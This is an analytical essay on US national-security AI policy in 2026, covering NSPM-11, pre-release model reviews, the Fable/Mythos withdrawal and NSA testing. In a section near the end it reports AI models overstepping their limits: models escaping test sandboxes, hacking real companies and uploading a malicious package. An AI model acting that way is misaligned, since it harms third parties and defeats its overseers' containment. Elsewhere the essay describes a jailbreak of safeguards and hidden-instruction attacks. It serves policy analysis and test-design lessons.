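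Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A commander worried about false alarms might tell a targeting assistant to list only trucks that two sensors have confirmed. Testers could then check whether the assistant obeys and whether it still does after several hours of other instructions. Internal behaviour is harder to test, because a model with a backdoor can give all the right answers until the trigger appears. Steerability also creates a risk, because an assistant that readily follows new instructions may follow ones an enemy has hidden in a document.

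Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. To test it, an exercise team could make the assistant start listing trucks in the wrong valley and time how long the operators take to notice and stop it. If they take four minutes and the assistant sends a target to the guns every 30 seconds, it will have sent eight bad targets. The delay depends on the crew and the screen as much as on the model, so a benchmark of the model alone would not measure it.

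The definitions are sensible and could be very useful to a test team. The memorandum lets agencies decide what counts as passing, as Biden's framework did.

### The rule against vendor interference

The dispute with Anthropic clearly influenced the assurance pillar. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies can do this through contracts or "other means".

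The rule covers what a supplier is able to do, regardless of its intent. Anthropic's arrangement for classified networks seems to meet most of the rule already, because the company says it has no access to a model after delivery. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can always switch it off, even if its contract forbids this, so for essential systems the agencies may need a copy on computers they control.

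The rule should help testers because, if a supplier cannot change a model without approval, troops keep using the version that testers examined. But it could also slow urgent repairs, since a supplier that finds a serious flaw must wait for an official to approve the fix. Agencies could shorten this delay by agreeing beforehand on a short set of tests for emergency updates.

How the rule applies to refusals is less clear. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, delivers it, and never accesses or changes it again. The company has arguably prevented some uses, but the government could have found the refusals by testing and declined to accept the model. Usage terms in a contract are a similar case, because they limit what officers may do without giving the supplier any technical control.

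As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement extends to subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes including testing and threat intelligence, and must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days. The testing exception is useful because the government could not otherwise examine an excluded company's models, which may be among the most dangerous.

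*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations by Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who formerly directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy. Horowitz questions how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Nguyen regards contract terms and a choice of suppliers as the government's main sources of leverage over technology it cannot build itself. He also thinks the memorandum does not settle the central question of the dispute, which is whether companies, the president, the courts or Congress should decide what a military AI system may lawfully do. He would give that job to Congress.

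### A test range, partnerships and standard methods

NSPM-11 calls for a plan, within 90 days, to give national security agencies enough computing power. The plan should include an "AI test range" if Congress provides the money. The manager of DARPA's SABER programme had pointed out in 2025 that the Pentagon needs one. The memorandum does not describe the range, but the term appears in a clause about computing centres, so the range could be a secure cluster for running models rather than a site for physical tests, such as driving vehicles past painted signs.

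The memorandum also gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA AI Security Center 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology. The government could share intelligence about thieves, help vet staff, run joint red-team exercises and improve data-centre security. The memorandum specifically mentions distillation.

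These partnerships could fill a gap in section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defence law, which covers only AI that the Pentagon has acquired. A company could ask the NSA to help protect a model it has not yet sold to anyone. The government could also help vet job applicants, because intelligence agencies have information that companies cannot see. But a company that believes its security is already good enough can decline to take part.

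The most important clause for testing gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. The methods must cover how to check that a high-security system meets its requirements and how to keep it working afterwards. They go to the science adviser and the national cyber director for review, and to the public only "where appropriate".

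Congress had already given a very similar job to a team under the CDAO, which Section 1533 of the same defence law requires to finish an assessment framework for Pentagon AI by June 2027. NSPM-11 names neither the CDAO nor the operational test office. The two efforts could complement each other if the NSA concentrated on attacks and theft and the CDAO's team on whether a system does its job. If they do not coordinate, a programme office might have to run 300 trials under one set of rules and then repeat them under another because the two sets define failure differently.

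In January, Hegseth empowered the Barrier Removal Board to waive any test requirement not set by statute. The memorandum presumably prevents the board from waiving testing altogether, because a presidential directive outranks the secretary's strategy. But the memorandum requires only measures that assure "appropriate" reliability, security and other qualities, so the board could still cut a three-month trial to three days and argue that this was appropriate.

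### Comparison with the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The table's 2024 column includes the companion framework on agencies' own use of AI.

| Subject | National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing commercial models for hacking skills | The AI Safety Institute in unclassified tests, the NSA in classified ones | No provision; Executive Order 14409 puts the NSA director in charge of designation |
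| Testing them for help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | No provision in the public text |
| Industry's main contact | The institute, for voluntary testing | None for testing; four agencies seek security partnerships |
| Testing agencies' own AI | Realistic tests of high-impact uses, with evaluators from outside the development team where feasible | Standard methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence |
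| Prohibited uses | A specific list, including removing humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Reports on testing | Yearly reports to the president on findings and on how adequate the methods were | Methods go to two White House officials; no provision for reporting results |
| Other countries | Sought shared international norms | A strategy for sharing findings about threats from foreign AI with allies |

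Horowitz sees "more continuity than change". That seems fair for the general principles, since both memorandums hold people responsible for what AI does and call for testing. He also thought it made sense to update the rules on autonomous weapons, and notes that many people had expected it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise found that the new memorandum kept the language on human accountability and civil liberties but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

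The changes to testing are substantial, though. The biggest may be that there is no longer any public requirement to test commercial models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, since the executive order covers only hacking. Such tests can continue, because CAISI's mandate still includes biological and chemical weapons, its agreements with developers allow classified work, and the Energy Department could test for nuclear risks in its joint exercises with companies. A classified annex, due by 3 September, may also cover these risks. But a future energy secretary who wanted to save money could stop the nuclear tests without breaking any published presidential instruction.

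The prohibitions are also weaker. The 2024 framework, for example, required AI to be tested before it was used to estimate civilian casualties, and an inspector could check whether the testing had happened. A ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds little, because such surveillance is already illegal. Small Wars Journal called the civil liberties commitments among the clearest in any American AI policy, but pointed out that the memorandum creates no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce them. EPIC, a privacy group, dismissed the commitments as lip service.

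A new policy on governing AI in national security systems is also due by 3 September and could restore some of the detail. The policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 justifies replacing the 2024 memorandum by saying that it burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged a dangerous dependence on single suppliers. Until May 2026, the Pentagon did have only one supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks, but the fact sheet does not identify a clause in the old memorandum that caused this dependence.

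### Is this a more cautious policy?

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, sees the two directives as a turn towards caution after the administration had spent a year and a half mostly removing restrictions. He points to the early review of powerful models and the instruction to test. *Speed Over Caution*, published in Small Wars Journal, reads NSPM-11 in almost the opposite way, as its title suggests.

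The two directives probably differ in how cautious they are. The executive order is more cautious than the policy immediately before it, since it creates a way for the government to learn about a dangerous model before attackers can use it. NSPM-11 sets deadlines for buying models faster and for writing test methods, but it doesn't require anyone to hold back a model that hasn't yet been through those tests. An official can follow the adoption pillar by installing a new model within a week and leave assurance for later.

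Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, still welcomed the memorandum and praised its plans to update policies and recruit technical experts, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. Such experts are clearly needed, since the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was badly short of staff. NSPM-11 provides for special pay and a reserve of outside specialists. Small Wars Journal doubted that the reserve would be easy to build, because its members would need security clearances, could have conflicts over intellectual property and might earn far more elsewhere.

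Nguyen approves of the memorandum for requiring both speed and safeguards. He says it brings testing in-house, supported in part by independent evaluation. The public text calls for standard methods and a test range but does not mention independent evaluation. If the agency that wants a model also tests it, the testers may feel pressure to approve it. Congress created the operational test office to try to prevent the same problem with weapons. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the memorandum's main safeguards into law.

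Horowitz's main doubt was whether people would trust this White House to carry out a policy based on accountability. The wording cannot settle that.

### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons, and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon had taken more than ten years to replace the 2012 version. The new deadline allowed about 62 working days, while the Pentagon's own procedures allow 160 for a new policy document.

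A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update to the autonomous weapons policy posed to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The question was reasonable, because Hegseth had listed testing among the "blockers" to remove. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the department still disclosed little about which weapons had gone through the existing review.

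Several specialists wanted the rewrite to clarify what the directive covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the existing categories may not fit new platforms well. A weapon's category determines whether senior officials must review it. For example, a drone that an operator sends against one column of tanks is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the column scatters and the drone follows single tanks into a town, it is no longer obvious that the operator selected those targets.

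CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further by counting software as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate missile does the damage. That definition would cover much of what Maven has become, and possibly the targeting aid with 60 users that section 1533 leaves out. It could overload the senior officials, since such software changes far more often than a missile does. The Pentagon could avoid this by requiring realistic tests for all such software and reserving the senior review for systems that can strike without a person's approval.

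Small Wars Journal said the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses but keep a requirement for a "human in the loop" in lethal systems. The 2023 directive contains no such requirement. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force but permits autonomous weapons, as would an update that kept the same wording.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have finished a version without releasing it. The 2023 rules apply until a new version takes effect. The requirement to tell Congress about waivers should survive any rewrite, because lawmakers put it in the U.S. Code, in a section whose heading, as reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, refers to Pentagon guidance on autonomy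 in weapon systems in general. The Senate's defence bill could also have made parts of the directive's testing rules law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* explained, but negotiators were free to drop them.

New rules would not help much if programmes did not follow them, and GAO had found that programmes did not always follow the existing guidelines. The projects it reviewed included technology for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, where mistakes can kill people, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

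It is also unclear whether the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence submitted their standard test methods by 3 October. They could have met the deadline without telling anyone outside the government, since the memorandum requires them only to send the methods to two White House officials. The classified annex may remain secret even if finished. A company that wants to sell AI to the Pentagon may have to design a product for tests it has not seen.

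## How the voluntary tests have worked in practice, June to December 2026

Executive Order 14409 said its section on frontier models did not authorise a licensing system. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and was available only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the company received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models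 off for everyone, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same task to at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran this test itself, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share.

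Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. Anthropic benefits from a scale on which its own lapses look minor, but officials and companies need a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one before someone recalls a product.

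Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them.

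Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the withdrawal is harder to justify.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis strained. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries.

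It is also unclear what Anthropic exported. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable gets back only text, not the weights, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best reply is probably the risk of distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. The essay answers that the same rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it. A litigant challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the courts may never settle the question because Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

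### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that officials would approve customers case by case and thought the delay would let intelligence agencies spot threats before hostile governments could use the model.

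OpenAI agreed, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from the people defending networks. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared a general release for 9 July after technical testing. The limited preview lasted 13 days, well under the 30 days the executive order allows for early government access. But the government had not yet finished its framework for such reviews, so OpenAI could not have known exactly what the model had to do to pass.

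### Seven pages that nobody outside may read

The finished framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, one day before the deadline. Its title and length are public only because of a lawsuit, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. Officials previewed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others on 4 August. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how it would work, while others thought it was still evolving.

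For now, the framework exempts models whose developers publish the weights, though officials told the industry that they might include them later. The exemption is odd, because a review before release, if useful at all, is most useful for these models. A company can switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did, but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The group also asked who the "trusted partners" were and which laws gave the government its authority. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It cited three exemptions for the framework itself, which broadly protect classified information, information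 that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that filed its own request, called final agency decisions of this kind "textbook public records". The exemption for deliberations seems to fit drafts better than a finished policy, but the other two could still apply.

Mitchell also quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none "to hide how the program works". He seems right, since a list of steps, deadlines and confidentiality terms would not help anyone attack a power station. Semafor suggested, more charitably, that the government does not yet have much of a system to hide. If so, publishing an early version and inviting comments would have done little harm.

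### Is it a licensing system?

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare, and makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argues that the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, and that these steps together amount to a licence even though no single one does. He sees the order against Anthropic as a threat to the next company that hesitates. He also worries about favouritism, because under secret rules an administration could give its own party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested.

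Conner works for a liberal think tank, but some on the right agree with him. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the programme as in practice an involuntary approval regime.

The administration bases its reply on the wording of the order, which calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). Where a licence is required, selling without one is illegal, but OpenAI could apparently have ignored the request and legally launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June.

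But would a sensible company have refused? Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, and Anthropic then received an order backed by criminal penalties. Fable was offline for about 19 days. If OpenAI had cared only about lost days, accepting a 13-day limit would have made sense only if it thought the chance of a similar shutdown was above

13 ÷ 19 ≈ 68 per cent

That is a high figure, so fear of losing a few weeks of sales does not fully explain OpenAI's decision. A shutdown after launch would also have cut off customers who had started to rely on the model, and might have lasted longer than Anthropic's. OpenAI may also have wanted the government's help in finding weaknesses. The pressure was real, but compliance alone doesn't prove a company was coerced.

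The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the "worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. It also raises the suspicion that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider policy, although the quarrel may explain why Anthropic got a legal order instead of a request.

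A formal permit system would probably fail in court without a new law, according to Just Security. An informal request is much harder to challenge because there is no decision for a judge to review. Conner wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

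The strongest evidence for Conner's view came in December. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios article (VandeHei, 2026), reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". It did not name the models or say what happened to them.

### The NSA's reach and CAISI's silence

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". That goes well beyond the executive order, which offers the government early access only to models above the NSA's threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* points out that "access" can mean several things. The agency could use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or test it against classified networks.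 Kosiba did not say whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model.

CAISI's public role seemed to be shrinking. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, which had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote about this to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He called the NSA's expertise critical but asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside it and, where possible, publish. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

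CAISI was publishing again by late July, when it released reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, but CAISI had stopped devoting reports to American models long before June, so the order may have changed less than it seemed to. The order's effect shows in the Fable dispute, where the public learned CAISI's view of the safeguards only because Anthropic chose to mention it.

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, because he oversees the intelligence agencies. Little of the force's work appears to be public. Its leadership suggests that the intelligence agencies, not the Commerce Department, now have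 influence with the president on testing.

### Models that broke out of their tests

Several models hacked real companies during tests while officials were working out how to test models for hacking skills. Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because Irregular, a contractor, had set up a test wrongly. Fortune (2026) reported that the model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Google confirmed a similar case in September.

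Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the testers had told its models they were in a simulation, although a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

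The incidents exposed a problem in the design of hacking tests. A good test looks real, because a model that recognises an artificial target may behave differently. But if the simulation looks just like the real internet, a model that ends up on the real internet is less likely to notice. Telling the model that everything is simulated makes this worse, because it gives the model a reason to ignore warning signs. Instructions therefore can't replace isolating the test computers. Their network needs to block every outside connection by default, and someone other than the person who set it up should check it.

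Small error rates add up when companies run many tests. Suppose one test in 1,000 has a faulty barrier. Over 2,000 tests, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

If a second barrier has the same error rate and fails independently of the first, the chance that both fail in the same test drops to about 0.2 per cent. If one contractor sets up both from the same faulty template, the second adds almost no protection. Testers also need an alarm that stops a run as soon as the model contacts an outside address, since days of unnoticed activity can do far more harm than the first few minutes.

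The voluntary framework is poorly suited to preventing such accidents. The government can get access in the weeks before release, but a company may run dangerous tests for months before that. The framework also relies on companies to report what went wrong. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for compulsory reporting, with powers to investigate serious incidents.

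The federal government has mostly responded with questions. On 3 August, senators including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner wrote to the administration, partly because of OpenAI's breakout, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). NIST's autumn advice on preparing for such incidents addresses the technical problem more directly, but it is not binding.

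### The cryptography request

The next dispute was about research rather than a release. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making faster progress on such problems than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

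In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency made the request weeks before it became public. Barrett (2026) describes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* how the NSA pushed back on the reports on 8 December, so exactly what it asked for remains disputed.

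OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but did not announce a pause. In a separate statement, Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

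There is a good case for caution, because a software company can often repair a flaw in days, but replacing a weak encryption method means changing vast numbers of devices. An enemy can also record encrypted messages now and read them once the method is broken. If an agency needs five years to replace its encryption, and the last messages it sends under the old system must stay secret for ten years after that, the old method must remain unbroken for 15 years. VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the companies' work.

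A pause at two companies would not stop research elsewhere, though. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The NSA also has its own interest because it breaks codes, and a rule that routes new code-breaking methods through a team it coordinates with could give it a head start. In its favour, it published a warning and guidance on moving to stronger encryption sooner than the companies had expected, as an agency trying to protect the public would.

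### Who should test?

The encryption findings are the best example of why some testing has to be secret. A civilian evaluator who published such a weakness would give attackers a method years before defenders could replace the old systems. Publishing a benchmark built from unrepaired software flaws would do the same on a smaller scale. The NSA's knowledge of undisclosed attack methods also counts in its favour as a tester. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models. CAISI's published work suggests that this is too strong, but nobody disputes that the NSA has far more people than CAISI.

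These arguments support keeping a test's contents secret much more strongly than keeping its conclusions secret. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a civilian body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the series that the White House held back in June, had never done so.

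The British institute also reported that it had turned the safeguards off, that the network had no active defenders, and that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Readers can discount the result accordingly. Publishing these details doesn't show criminals how to break into anything, although it does show them which models are worth stealing or misusing. If the NSA made a similar setup error in a classified test, the company might get a "covered" label and never learn why.

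Outside scrutiny would also have been useful in June. Anthropic questioned whether the Amazon demonstration showed a special danger simply by running it on other models. CAISI could have done the same in a day or two and published a short comparison without repeating the exploit. The public still cannot tell whether the government had a better reason for the order or withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over something that eight other models could do.

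Civilian testers can also test for a wider range of risks. The NSA's benchmark measures only hacking, while CAISI's mandate is wider. Neither clearly covers a model that ignores signs that it has left its test environment. Foreign customers and allies may also trust a standards agency more than a spy agency. Conner asks whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the US government could lose the second opinion that Britain has provided since 2024.

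The NSA also has a conflict of interest. According to The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, it has been using Mythos experimentally, both to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If Mythos found a flaw in a router used by both a Chinese ministry and an American hospital, the NSA could report the flaw to protect the hospital, or keep it secret to read the ministry's traffic. A civilian agency would not be tempted to keep the flaw secret, and it would have less reason to want exclusive access to a dangerous model.

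The NSA is therefore the right body to run the most sensitive hacking tests, but it shouldn't be the only judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

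The proposal would protect the tests from the companies' influence better than from the Pentagon's. Several of these centres depend largely on defence funding, and the Pentagon wants new models quickly. An extra assessor would also take up part of a 30-day window. But an assessor could check the benchmark before any model arrives, without delaying a release. For example, it could confirm that the benchmark has enough tasks to distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

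The federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network could then see whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant would know what it lacked. This would be the easiest reform to adopt, because the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark. Publishing them would also make the favouritism that Conner fears easier to spot.

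The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* separately proposes giving the Commerce Department its own research centre to measure and evaluate models. The laboratory could recruit from the same pool as industry, which government offices find hard to do. This would address the most practical objection to civilian testing, that civilian agencies have too few experts, but the laboratory would probably need much more money than CAISI now receives.
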